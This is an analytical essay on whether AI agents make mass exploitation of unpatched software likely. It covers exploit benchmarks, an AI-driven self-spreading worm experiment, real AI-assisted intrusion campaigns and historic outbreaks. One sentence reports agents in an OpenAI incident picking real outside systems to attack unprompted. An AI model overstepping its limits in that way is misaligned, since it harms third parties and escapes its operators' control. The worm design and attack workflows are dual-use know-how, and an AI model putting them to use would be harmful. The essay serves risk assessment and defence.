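High scores on V8 and the Linux kernel do not necessarily mean that an agent can exploit an outdated online shop. Browser exploits require precise control of a computer's memory, whereas an agent attacking a website often has to work out how an unfamiliar application behaves from the pages it returns. A model that can write browser exploits will probably handle many old web flaws, especially with a public exploit to adapt, but it would be better to test this than to assume it.

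### From a security fix to an exploit

The benchmarks measure whether an agent can write an exploit, but speed also matters for n-days because owners are installing the fix while the agent works. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models recent security fixes for Firefox and Windows and timed how long the models took to write exploits.

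The Firefox test used 18 fixes to the browser's JavaScript engine. The models received the code changes and a severity rating but had no internet access. An exploit counted only if it read a secret file that the engine should not have been able to reach, and if it failed on the fixed version. Mythos Preview wrote its first exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. With its safeguards off, the publicly available Opus 4.8 wrote two.

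Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before it sends them to users. For the fixes in this test, the median delay was 19 days. During that time, attackers can study a fix, but ordinary users cannot install it, however careful they are. Under the definitions of many cyber thresholds, it is therefore unclear whether a model that exploits a flaw during this period, without having discovered it, has used a zero-day.

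For Windows, Xiao and colleagues tested the models on 21 kernel flaws that became public after the models' training data ended. This was harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the models had to compare the compiled programs before and after the fix. An exploit counted as successful if it gave a user with few privileges complete control of the machine. Mythos Preview succeeded on eight flaws for a total of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model succeeded on any, although Opus 4.8 came close.

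An attacker pays to develop an exploit once and can then use it many times. If a $2,000 exploit worked on all 20,000 neglected servers in the earlier example, development would cost ten cents per server. A benchmark's cost per success is a poor estimate of the cost per victim, partly because the attacker doesn't have to pay an agent to break into each server from scratch.

The Windows exploits could not have captured those servers by themselves, because they work only for someone who already has access to the machine. The Firefox exploits worked against the browser's engine running on its own. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a real campaign also requires finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. They still conclude that a lone operator without specialised expertise can turn a month of fixes into exploits in an afternoon. The claim about speed is well supported for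 some flaws, but the claim about expertise is less certain, because experienced security researchers built the test environment and prepared the material the models worked from.

Owners who postpone fixes because Microsoft rates exploitation as unlikely could be leaving open flaws that a model can already exploit. Microsoft had rated exploitation of 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those, and it produced a full exploit for one with the lowest rating.

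### How quickly open-weight models followed

Mythos Preview was available only to selected partners, but a developer that restricts its own model cannot control what others release. Lbath and colleagues tried to measure how quickly such abilities spread. They mapped what AI systems have done on real software since 2024, rating how much of each task the system did without human help and how many of its results were correct. The task closest to exploiting n-days is what they call validation, which means proving that a suspected flaw is real, for example with a working exploit.

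By one account, AI systems in early 2024 mostly performed individual steps that people had specified. Around June 2025, agents began to find and validate flaws without help, and most of their results held up. The main evidence for that month came from the security company XBOW, whose agent had reported flaws to companies that pay for such reports. Those companies had judged 72% of 886 closed reports to be genuine. Open-weight models reached the same level in April 2026, when Chrome's developers confirmed flaws reported by an agent running on Kimi K2.5.

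Open-weight models were therefore about ten months behind the first system. At expert level, where roughly nine in ten results are correct, the delay was nearly 14 months. Lbath and colleagues regard both figures as upper bounds because a model may have had the ability before anyone documented its use. Across 12 security benchmarks, the delay was about eight months. They also cite estimates of four to seven months from AISI and the research group Epoch AI.

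The shortest gap was the four months between Mythos Preview reaching Anthropic's partners and the release of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, and had delayed releasing its weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lbath and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison on browser-engine flaws in which GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that, for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 had also turned fixes into working exploits before users received the updates.

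The map's dates are approximate. AI agents gathered and scored most of the evidence, from a collection of about 53,000 sources. When two of the researchers scored 16 recent entries themselves, they agreed with the agents on the level of autonomy in only ten of them. They then tightened the rules, had the agents score everything again and reviewed every step of the result. After that, they agreed on the highest level in 15 of 16 cases.

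The map's measure of correctness is the share of delivered results that are right, so an agent that reports ten flaws, all real, and misses a thousand would get a perfect score. This measure is useful to software maintainers, who have to read the reports, but it cannot show what share of vulnerable servers an agent could exploit.

### A worm that adapts to each machine

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested a worm, which is much closer to mass exploitation. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of exploits, so owners can stop it by fixing the flaws they target. This worm instead used an AI model to examine each machine, work out a way in and copy itself across.

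The worm ran on an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Guan and colleagues designed the surrounding software to make up for the model's limited skill. The software divided an attack into stages, such as finding machines, gaining access, obtaining administrator rights and replicating, and gave the model only the information relevant to the current stage. It called the model separately to make a plan, check it against earlier failures, carry out an action and judge the progress. After several failures, it made the model try another theory about the machine's weakness, which GPT-4 had rarely done by itself in 2024. Ready-made tools handled routine work that small models often get wrong. Copies of the worm shared passwords and divided up the targets.

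The researchers released the worm in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, set up to resemble a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. They had given every machine at least one weakness. Some were published flaws, including the one that the WannaCry worm used in 2017, and others were default passwords or bad settings. Any machine could reach any other, and the network had no antivirus software or active monitoring.

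In 15 seven-day runs without human help, the worm on average identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The 23.1 machines are 70% of the 33-machine network. Guan and colleagues give this share as 73.8%, but that figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified.

Individual attempts to break in succeeded only 44% of the time. In two thirds of the failures, the model chose a suitable technique but wrote faulty code. The worm made up for this by retrying, so one copy could break into a machine after another had failed. Attacks on web applications were among those that failed more often, partly because the model hallucinated pages. This calls for caution about the 20,000 online shops, although newer models may do better.

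The worm could also exploit vulnerabilities that became public after its model's training ended. On machines with vulnerabilities from April and May 2026, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the three test cases, the researchers supplied a document with public exploit instructions. The result shows that a small model can apply new instructions to a real machine, which is easier than working out an exploit from a fix.

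Guan and colleagues argue that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the worm runs on stolen computing power. In the main runs, however, the model ran on a shared pool of the researchers' own GPUs. In a separate test, the worm installed the model on a captured GPU machine and started a new copy in 68.8% of 32 attempts. No run required the worm to operate entirely on captured hardware. The network also included five machines designated as having GPUs. A small business's web server is unlikely to have a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, like the one in the experiment, so an attack on such businesses would probably need to get its computing power elsewhere.

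The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half of the 33 machines, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. A worm with one fixed exploit can spread far faster, but only to machines with that flaw. Faster chips and better models should narrow the difference in speed.

Because the network was artificial, the 70% figure is closer to a success rate against soft targets that the worm has already found. It does not estimate how much of a real company's network the worm would compromise. Even so, a model well below the frontier could break into a varied set of these targets without human guidance, and it did not need a zero-day or a way past active defences.

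### From a working exploit to harm

An attacker with a working exploit still needs to find systems it works on. Benchmarks don't test this step because they supply the target, and in the worm experiment every machine was vulnerable. On the internet, the attacker has to scan for the right software and version among many systems that are patched or irrelevant. Free tools already do much of this, so the omission probably matters less for web servers than for software that is hard to detect from outside.

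The exploit then has to reach its target. A browser exploit needs a person to open a malicious page, while a Windows exploit of the kind Xiao and colleagues tested needs an earlier break-in. Exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing web server requires neither, so such flaws are especially suitable for mass exploitation.

Reliability matters more in real attacks than on ExploitBench, where agents can submit as many versions as they like within their turns. A failed attack on a real server may crash it or alert its owner. Cheng and colleagues describe one V8 flaw for which known exploits worked only some of the time, and for which Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. But an unreliable exploit can still be profitable in mass exploitation, since one that fails on half of 20,000 servers still gives the attacker 10,000.

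After breaking in, an attacker may need to keep access when the machine restarts, hide from security software, and move to other machines on the same network. These steps are hard at a well-defended bank and often much easier at an organization where nobody reads the logs. A benchmark that omits them is therefore more misleading about well-defended targets than about poorly defended ones.

Finally, the attacker has to turn access into money or damage. They may look for valuable data, encrypt files and demand payment, or sell the access to someone else, as the WP-SHELLSTORM crew did. This may be the hardest part to scale, since 20,000 small businesses have different data and may not all be able to pay a ransom. Language models could do some of this work too, but none of the n-day benchmarks measures it, so a high score on ExploitBench is no evidence that they can.

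Some evidence from outside the benchmarks suggests that agents can perform the intermediate steps. Guan and colleagues cite a test on a live company network in which an AI system outperformed nine of ten professional security testers. They also cite an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, in which a Claude agent did 80–90% of the work, from exploring networks to extracting data, and people intervened at only four to six decision points. In the July incident at OpenAI, the agents went further in one respect by choosing real outside systems to attack without being told to.

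Less capable attackers have benefited as well. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described a hacker who often gave Claude only vague instructions. The model looked for exposed services, identified possible flaws, wrote exploits, checked that it had access and collected data. The hacker used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but in Lawfare's assessment an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer could now do the same. This single case does not show how often such attacks succeed, but it covers more of the steps that lead to harm than any of the exploit benchmarks. So far, Lbath and colleagues have found no noticeable fall in the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first recorded attack using it.

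## Why are many weak targets left alone, and is AI changing that?

Attackers have left many weak systems alone because breaking into them cost more than it was likely to earn, or because the few people with enough skill had better targets. AI agents can reduce both obstacles. In early 2026, an attacker of modest ability used AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls without exploiting a flaw in any of them. Public records do not yet show attackers using new flaws sooner, but those records do not include the number of victims.

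### When an attack pays

In the simplest economic model, an attacker attacks when p × V > C, where p is the chance of success, V is the payoff and C is the cost of the attempt.

Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting $5,000 out of a small accountancy firm. An attempt is worth 0.20 × $5,000 = $1,000 on average. If it costs $2,000 in skilled labour, the attacker expects to lose $1,000 and ignores the firm. If an AI agent can do the same work for $50, the attacker expects to gain $950 and goes ahead, even though the firm is no easier to attack and no more lucrative than before.

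An attack breaks even when its chance of success is C ÷ V, which is 40% with skilled labour and 1% with the agent. Cheaper attacks therefore put some fairly well-defended firms at risk too, as long as a failed attempt costs the attacker little.

The important cost is what an attacker spends to add one more victim. Free tools had already brought that close to zero for some attacks on websites, which helps explain how the WP-SHELLSTORM crew could install backdoors on about 25,000 sites. A cheap AI agent changes little for such attacks. It should matter more where each victim requires some individual work, such as adapting an exploit to an unusual setup or working out which stolen files are worth money.

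### Trailing-edge organisations

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, apply this reasoning to "trailing-edge" organisations, which rely on old software, have few security staff and struggle to install fixes quickly. They contrast these with leading-edge organisations such as Google, which spend heavily on defence and can change their systems as threats change.

Much of the debate about whether AI favours attackers or defenders assumes that defenders will invest. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), whose work Murphy and Stone discuss, found that extra investment by both sides tends to help attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high. A defender who spends enough can hope to find nearly every flaw before attackers do, but this does little to protect a firm that doesn't install fixes for flaws others have already found.

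Murphy and Stone cite UK government figures to show how common such firms are. Among UK businesses, 32% required staff to install security fixes within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had trained any staff in cybersecurity in the previous year.

A firm without a patching policy may still patch quickly, since its computers may update themselves, and having a policy doesn't guarantee fast patching. The American credit agency Equifax had a policy in 2017, but it relied on employees knowing which software ran where. After a warning about a flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, staff finished patching within days but missed one old application. Attackers began exploiting it two months later, and Equifax took another 76 days to notice. Years earlier, an audit had led to recommendations that the company automate its patching and keep an accurate inventory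 of its machines.

Equifax held records on about 148 million Americans, so it was worth attacking even if attackers were scarce. Cheap AI agents would probably raise the risk more for a small firm that nobody has bothered to attack.

Some owners cannot patch even when they want to. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that was disclosed in 2014, had a simple fix. But many industrial controllers and network devices had OpenSSL built in, so their owners had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to test and release an update, and they never got one if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

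Murphy and Stone suspect that much of the neglect is calculated. Firms spend little on security because they do not expect an attack, and tend to spend far more after one. They also bear only part of the cost when customers' data leaks. This is plausible, but the UK figures would look much the same if many managers had never thought about security.

### Attacker scarcity

An attacker's time is limited as well as costly. *Offense at Scale*, an essay by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, says that many defences depend on attackers being scarce. In its example, a software company with 50 employees faces little risk of an expert, targeted intrusion, even if its defences are poor, because the people capable of one have more valuable targets.

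Attackers' limited capacity can protect a firm even when attacking it would be profitable. For example, a crew that can carry out ten intrusions a month but knows of 1,000 profitable targets would attack the ten best and leave the other 990 alone. If AI agents let the crew carry out 500 intrusions a month, it would attack another 490 firms, even if those firms were no richer and their defenses no weaker than before.

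Murphy and Stone give some evidence that skill has been scarce. The ransomware group Conti listed job openings that required considerable knowledge and training. Ablon and Bogart (2017) found that turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average, and that vulnerability researchers stayed at their best for only about three years. Well-paid software jobs also attract the same people.

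But low payoffs could also explain this neglect. According to Murphy and Stone, Herley (2012) concluded that attackers choose targets where a successful exploit is very likely to make money. More attackers alone won't make a bakery's server a good target if it holds nothing worth stealing. The attack has to become cheaper, or somebody has to find a new way to profit from it.

More people do seem to have the skill to find and report flaws. Lbath and colleagues found that CVE records from the first ten months of 2026 credited 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987 a year earlier. First-time finders received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025, after their share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025. Only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder, and people who report flaws may differ a lot from people who exploit them. Even so, one would expect this sort of change if AI were making expertise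 less scarce.

Irregular argues that AI can make attackers less scarce without running a whole attack, because a person can do the rest if a model speeds up the hardest steps. One of the company's tests, Spell Bound, requires a model to find the mathematical weakness in an unusual digital signature scheme and forge signatures. Until recently, experts could do such tasks but leading models could not. Few attackers would need to break such a scheme to get into a 50-person company, so the test is better evidence of the risk to hardened targets than to weak ones.

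### What cheap break-ins leave unchanged

Making money from a break-in takes further work, such as negotiating with a ransomware victim and laundering the payment. If this work costs M for each successful break-in, an attack is profitable only when p × (V − M) > C. With M at $3,000, the accountancy firm is still worth attacking with a $50 agent, because the expected return is 0.20 × $2,000 = $400. With M at $4,800, the expected return is only $40, which is less than the $50 spent on the agent.

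Easier break-ins will therefore lead to many more attacks only if the later work is easy too, or if the attacker can sell the access. The WannaCry worm hit hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017 but, according to Murphy and Stone, brought in only about $250,000 in ransom. Language models can probably take over much of the negotiation. Laundering the money seems harder to automate, since it may depend on bank accounts and people willing to risk arrest.

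Police and governments also limit attacks. Investigators have identified many attackers from their habits, such as reusing the same malware, and the United States has had suspects arrested abroad. China and Russia often pressure their own hackers to hold back, to avoid diplomatic trouble. Murphy and Stone expect AI to weaken this deterrent, because it can write new code for each attack and work at all hours without revealing its operator's habits.

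Some AI-assisted attackers have not hidden their work well. In both of the real campaigns described below, investigators recovered files that revealed how the attacker worked. But investigators learn the most about careless attackers, so these cases can't show how many others have escaped notice.

Victims may also patch faster as attacks increase, which lowers p. The accountancy firm would have to cut the attacker's chance of success from 20% to below 1% to make the $50 attack unprofitable. Automatic updates and two-factor authentication might achieve that against an attacker who tries only old flaws and weak passwords.

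Murphy and Stone doubt that trailing-edge firms will adapt quickly. Security staff are already scarce, and many firms would be trying to hire them at once. Equifax had spent two years trying to modernise its security before the breach and still had not met several key objectives. AI could help by keeping an up-to-date inventory of a firm's machines, which might have revealed Equifax's forgotten application. But someone has to connect such a tool to each firm's particular mix of systems, and trailing-edge firms are short of people who can.

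### Are attackers using new flaws sooner?

Lbath and colleagues examined more than 300,000 CVE records from the past decade to see whether attackers are using new flaws sooner, as might be expected if AI makes exploits easier to develop. The time from disclosure to attack did not change noticeably, but the number of new records more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026.

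Their measure of attacks relies on CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which lists a flaw once it has reliable evidence that someone has exploited it. Among flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Public exploit code appeared slightly later in 2026, a median of five days after the record, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

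The security company Mandiant, whose figures Lbath and colleagues also cite, reports that the average time from a fix to the first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, and to an estimated minus seven days in 2025. The negative average means that attacks tended to begin before the fix. Most of the fall happened before AI systems were finding flaws in real software, so AI can't be the main cause.

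Both sets of figures could be right, because they measure different things. Mandiant counts from the fix to the first observed attack. Lbath and colleagues count from the CVE record to the date CISA lists the flaw, which may be well after the first attack. Mandiant also uses a mean, which a few extreme cases can move a long way. Suppose attackers started using one flaw 60 days before its fix, and four others 2, 3, 5 and 15 days after theirs. The median would be three days after the fix, but the mean would be seven days before it.

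The PHP2Shell flaws show how much the measured delay depends on the events chosen. The first exploitation attempts that Arghire reported came four days before the fixes, which makes the delay minus four days. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), a page of data from a company that runs decoy servers, gives a delay of plus five days from the public CVE records to CISA's listing on 26 October.

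Neither measure is very informative about neglected systems. The 90-day limit excludes flaws that attackers first use long after disclosure, and both measures track only the time until the first attack. If attackers start on the third day, the delay is the same whether they go on to breach 200 firms or 20,000. The CISA data for 2026 also include only flaws recorded up to mid-July, before the release of GLM-5.3 or Astra.

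Attackers could also exploit many more flaws without moving any faster. In *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026), Clubic reported the security firm VulnCheck's finding that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, if the number of recorded flaws doubled from 50,000 to 100,000, the number exploited would rise from 700 to 1,400, and owners would have about twice as many urgent fixes to install.

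Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have coped with the additional flaws, or that attackers may not yet be using AI at scale or in ways that public catalogues record. They found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents. The records are therefore good evidence against a general acceleration up to mid-2026, but weak evidence on whether more small firms are becoming victims.

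### A low-skilled attacker and 600 firewalls

One campaign in early 2026 closely resembles what the economic account predicts. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report by Amazon's threat investigators, describes an attacker who compromised more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February, or about 15 a day. The attacker spoke Russian, apparently wanted money, and was probably one person or a small group.

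The attacker scanned the internet for FortiGate firewalls whose management pages were open to outsiders, then tried commonly reused passwords. Amazon saw no exploitation of any FortiGate flaw, and two-factor authentication would have stopped many of these logins. Because the attacker could get into these weak targets without a zero-day or an n-day, a test of how well a model exploits known flaws would miss this kind of campaign.

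The firewalls held passwords and maps of the networks behind them. The attacker sorted through this information with AI-written scripts and used it to enter the victims' internal networks. At several organisations, the attacker stole the complete database of staff login details. The attacker also targeted backup servers, as ransomware gangs often do to stop victims from restoring their files. Amazon considered the activity consistent with preparations for ransomware but did not report that the attacker had deployed any.

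The attacker used AI at every stage. They relied on at least two commercial services, one for most of the programming and planning and another to help move through networks. In one case, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach more machines. The attacker's many custom tools would normally have been a sign of a well-funded team.

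The attacker mostly failed against harder targets. The attacker's notes record failures against services that were patched or closed to outside connections, and describe one victim's key systems as "well-protected". Attempts to exploit known flaws inside the networks also largely failed, because the attacker could not fix exploits that didn't work. When a network proved difficult, the attacker moved on. This makes sense when C is low, because trying another target takes less effort than persisting with a hard one.

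Amazon's investigators judged that a campaign of this size would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team. Their judgment is informed but hard to check, because criminals were guessing passwords automatically long before language models existed. AI probably helped more after the break-ins, when the attackers had to make sense of hundreds of different networks. Amazon gives no figures for failed logins or money earned, so neither p nor V is known. Several of the firewalls belonged to the same organisations, so there were fewer victims than devices.

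This attacker had trouble with exploits, but an equally unskilled one might now get much further with known flaws. The campaign ended in February, before Mythos Preview reached Anthropic's partners and about six months before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

### PHP2Shell after the fixes

PHP2Shell seemed ideal for mass exploitation, because the attack needs no password and many servers run old versions of PHP. Lbath and colleagues also say three parties reported the same flaw within six weeks, so more than one team knew of it before the fixes.

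Owners reacted quickly. Constantin reported that Japanese banks went offline, and *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) described mass patching worldwide. Some defenders had protection even before PHP's official fixes came out. The security company CrowdSec had released a rule that blocked the malicious requests 3 hours and 47 minutes earlier, according to its *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026).

Many attackers tried. GreyNoise counted 209,276 attempts by 28 October, and CrowdSec saw requests from 1,187 internet addresses in five days. *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the operators of a Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, had joined the attacks. But GreyNoise confirmed only two successes, both from the same address and against decoy servers that it had left vulnerable.

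The low cost of each attempt helps explain this gap. If an attempt costs a tenth of a cent and success is worth $5,000, an attacker profits on average whenever the chance of success is better than one in five million.

The main obstacle was making the attack work reliably. The attack corrupts a server's memory, and an exploit that works on one server may fail on another with different settings. As of 26 October, CrowdSec knew of no public exploit that worked reliably on a default PHP installation. SC Media UK reported that a researcher at Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, but he had deliberately configured them to make attacks easier.

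A reliable exploit may have existed in private. According to SC Media UK, the head of the security firm Trail of Bits said his firm had one that worked on standard set-ups and gave full control of the server. The firm did not release it. If he was right, mass exploitation did not happen partly because of who had the exploit, so its absence does not prove that the attack was impractical.

Early reports of victims were also unreliable. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, first linked PHP2Shell to a break-in at a European government agency, then withdrew the claim because it could not confirm how the attackers got in. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reported the retraction and described a suspected North Korean group that was slowly scanning a selected list of 216 vulnerable or only partly protected servers.

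A better-documented intrusion became public on 28 October. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reported findings by the Israeli security firm Dream about a suspected China-linked attacker. Dream had observed the activity on 25 October, the day before SC Media UK reported that no successful attack was publicly known. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls.

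The attacker began with about 19,000 firewalls whose management pages were reachable from the internet. About 5,000 revealed their software version when scanned. The attacker kept only those in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea that ran a particular version of PHP, which left 240. An automated program then attacked these and took full control of 25. Three of those were in a network affiliated with the US government, and the attacker concentrated on them.

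The exploit was private, built for that model of firewall, and combined with a Linux flaw that had been public since May. Dream found Anthropic's Claude Code on the attacker's systems, along with a hacking tool set up to use models from DeepSeek and Kimi. The style of nearly 40 scripts also suggested that AI had helped write them. This evidence makes AI assistance likely, but it does not show how much of the work the models did, or whether the attacker could have managed without them.

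The firewalls ran PHP 8.0.30, and PHP's maintainers publish no official fix for that version. As with Heartbleed, a careful owner may have had to wait for the manufacturer. Owners could still have closed the management page to the internet, which would also have protected the FortiGate victims.

The attacker automated scanning and break-ins, as in mass exploitation, but the aim was espionage. It chose targets by country and passed over thousands of firewalls that had answered the scan. The exploit may not have worked on many of them. Even if it would have, an attacker would have had a reason to hold back, because wider use makes discovery more likely and prompts owners to patch. Once a reliable exploit becomes public, each attacker has much less to gain from holding back, because others will use it anyway.

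On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another PHP flaw that could let an attacker run code by a route similar to PHP2Shell's. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

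## How much damage have past episodes of mass exploitation done?

The largest well-documented losses come from NotPetya, a June 2017 attack that cost three organisations more than $900 million in total. A month earlier, WannaCry disrupted a third of the NHS trusts in England, which run hospitals and other health services. Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in software on perhaps hundreds of millions of devices, led to much less recorded harm than experts had expected. In 2023, a criminal group stole data on up to 96 million people from users of the file-transfer program MOVEit, but estimates of the cost are still largely guesswork.

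People often describe all four as attacks on known flaws that careless owners had failed to patch. Only WannaCry fits that description well.

### WannaCry and the English hospitals

WannaCry was a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. On 12 May 2017, it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office. The worm used a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files within an organisation. CISA's *Petya Ransomware* (2017) dates Microsoft's fix to 14 March, 59 days before the attack. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems, had sent trusts two alerts about it.

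Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, so their owners could have installed the fix. A minority ran the older Windows XP, for which Microsoft no longer released fixes. Some of those were built into equipment such as MRI scanners. Hospitals could not update this equipment themselves, but they could have isolated it from the rest of the network. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 of the 236 trusts. None had passed, and NHS Digital had no power to make them improve.

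These were soft targets, but they were not small or obviously badly run. The National Audit Office found no clear link between infection and the health regulator's rating of a trust's leadership. Of the 34 trusts that the worm locked out of their devices, 23 employed more staff than the median trust. The worm could spread further in large Windows networks, and some trusts said that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows to maintain.

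Another 46 trusts reported disruption but were not infected. Many had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution, and some relied on records held by an infected trust. The worm also infected 603 other NHS organisations, nearly all of them GP practices (family doctors). Staff went back to pen and paper, and five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.

NHS England, which led the response, identified 6,912 cancelled appointments in the week of the attack and used the normal ratio of follow-up to first appointments to estimate a total of about 19,494. Neither number includes GP appointments. At least 139 patients lost an urgent referral for suspected cancer.

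No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient. NHS England expected trusts to report any harm through their usual channels, which are probably better at catching an obvious accident than a cancer diagnosed a few weeks late. The lack of reports is good evidence that there was no wave of deaths in emergency departments, but weaker evidence that nobody's health suffered.

The financial cost is unclear too. The NHS paid no ransom, and at the time of the investigation it had not calculated the cost of cancelled appointments, overtime and repairs. The attackers' small ransom income is a very poor measure of the damage they did.

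Luck did a lot to limit that damage. The worm was designed to contact a particular web domain, and on the first evening a security researcher used this as a kill-switch that stopped it from locking more devices. NHS England believes this is why 29 of the 34 locked-out trusts were in two regions, which the worm had reached early in the day. A further 21 trusts had machines that contacted the domain without being locked. Some of these contacts may only have been security staff making checks, but if all were real infections, 55 trusts could have lost devices without the kill-switch, even before any further spread.

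The timing helped as well. Most GP practices close at weekends, and by Sunday evening 44% of them had installed the fix.

### How NotPetya reached updated machines

NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017, about six weeks after WannaCry, and used the same Windows flaw as one way to spread. But it infected its first victims through a software update.

The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) of six Russian military intelligence officers alleges that the NotPetya attackers tampered with M.E.Doc, an accounting program that firms use to send tax information to the Ukrainian government. The charges are accusations, although the US government had already publicly blamed the Russian military. According to the indictment, the attackers added hidden functions to the program's updates in April, May and June. On 27 June, they redirected its update traffic for a little over three hours to their own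 server, which sent out NotPetya. At this stage, companies that installed the program's updates promptly were at least as exposed as those that ignored them.

Inside a network, the malware copied login details from infected computers and used them, with ordinary Windows administration tools, to reach other machines. CISA found that in most cases this was its most effective way of spreading. The prosecutors said the malware exploited the Windows flaws only if its other methods failed. Microsoft had fixed those flaws 105 days earlier, but the fix didn't stop the malware from using stolen login details. *Petya/NotPetya*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, quotes a researcher who said this was why updated machines could still be infected. The Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Alert* warned that one infected computer with an administrator's login could be enough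 to infect an entire organisation.

*Petya weren't expecting this* (Kelley, 2017) reported affected systems in 65 countries by the following day. *6 Russian intelligence officers indicted by U.S. for alleged cyber attacks* (Ward) puts the number of victims at more than 300. This count can't be compared directly with WannaCry's 200,000 computers, because a single victim could be a multinational company with thousands of machines.

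Prosecutors listed what three victims of NotPetya spent on response and recovery: about $400 million by FedEx after the attack on its subsidiary TNT Express, more than $500 million by a large American drugmaker, and more than $2 million by Heritage Valley, a health system in Pennsylvania. Estimates of the worldwide cost run as high as $10 billion, according to CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks*. The three losses make up less than a tenth of that, so most of the total depends on figures that are much harder to check. Even $10 billion is far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

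Dollar losses are a poor measure of harm to patients, as the infection at Heritage Valley shows. The malware arrived through a connection to another organisation's infected network, spread using stolen logins, and affected two hospitals, 60 doctors' offices and 18 other sites. Heritage Valley lost about one two-hundredth as much money as FedEx, but for about a week its staff could not use important systems for cardiology, radiology and surgery, and they had to repeat laboratory tests before operations. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) called this a threat to public health and safety, but did not report any injuries.

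NotPetya displayed a ransom note demanding $300 in bitcoin, but the attackers could not restore the files of anyone who paid. Their aim was destruction, and prosecutors say they meant to hit Ukrainian organisations on the eve of a national holiday. NotPetya is only a partial example of mass exploitation because the attackers chose their first victims by country, although its later spread to hospitals in Pennsylvania was indiscriminate.

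The way the malware spread seems to have been the main limit on the damage. The Center for Internet Security did not believe that it spread over the open internet, as WannaCry had, and attributed the large outbreak to extensive connections between companies' networks. Some computer owners had probably also installed the Windows fix because of WannaCry, which would have closed one of the malware's routes.

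### Log4Shell and the missing disaster

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to log their activity. Developers had built it into thousands of products, so many owners did not know they had it. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j that let an attacker run code on a server by getting a specially written message into its log. The attacker needed no password, and the flaw received the highest possible severity score.

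The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first investigation by a US government panel set up to study major cyber incidents. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported the flaw in Log4j on 24 November. Log4j's volunteer developers prepared the fix in public, as open-source projects often do. A Chinese security firm posted about the flaw on 9 December, and the developers rushed out the official fix the next day.

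The earliest known exploitation of Log4Shell began on 1 December, but it appeared to be someone testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration. The Cyber Safety Review Board found no other confirmed use before 9 December, even after examining classified information. Log4Shell was therefore a zero-day during the first attacks and an n-day during nearly all later ones.

One company saw a jump in scanning for the Log4j flaw less than two hours after it became public, and five days later the internet company Cloudflare was recording 400 attempts per second to exploit it. Criminals used the flaw to install ransomware and mine cryptocurrency on other people's servers, and state hackers used it too. Yet by July 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant Log4j attack on critical infrastructure, and it concluded that exploitation had generally been lower than many experts predicted.

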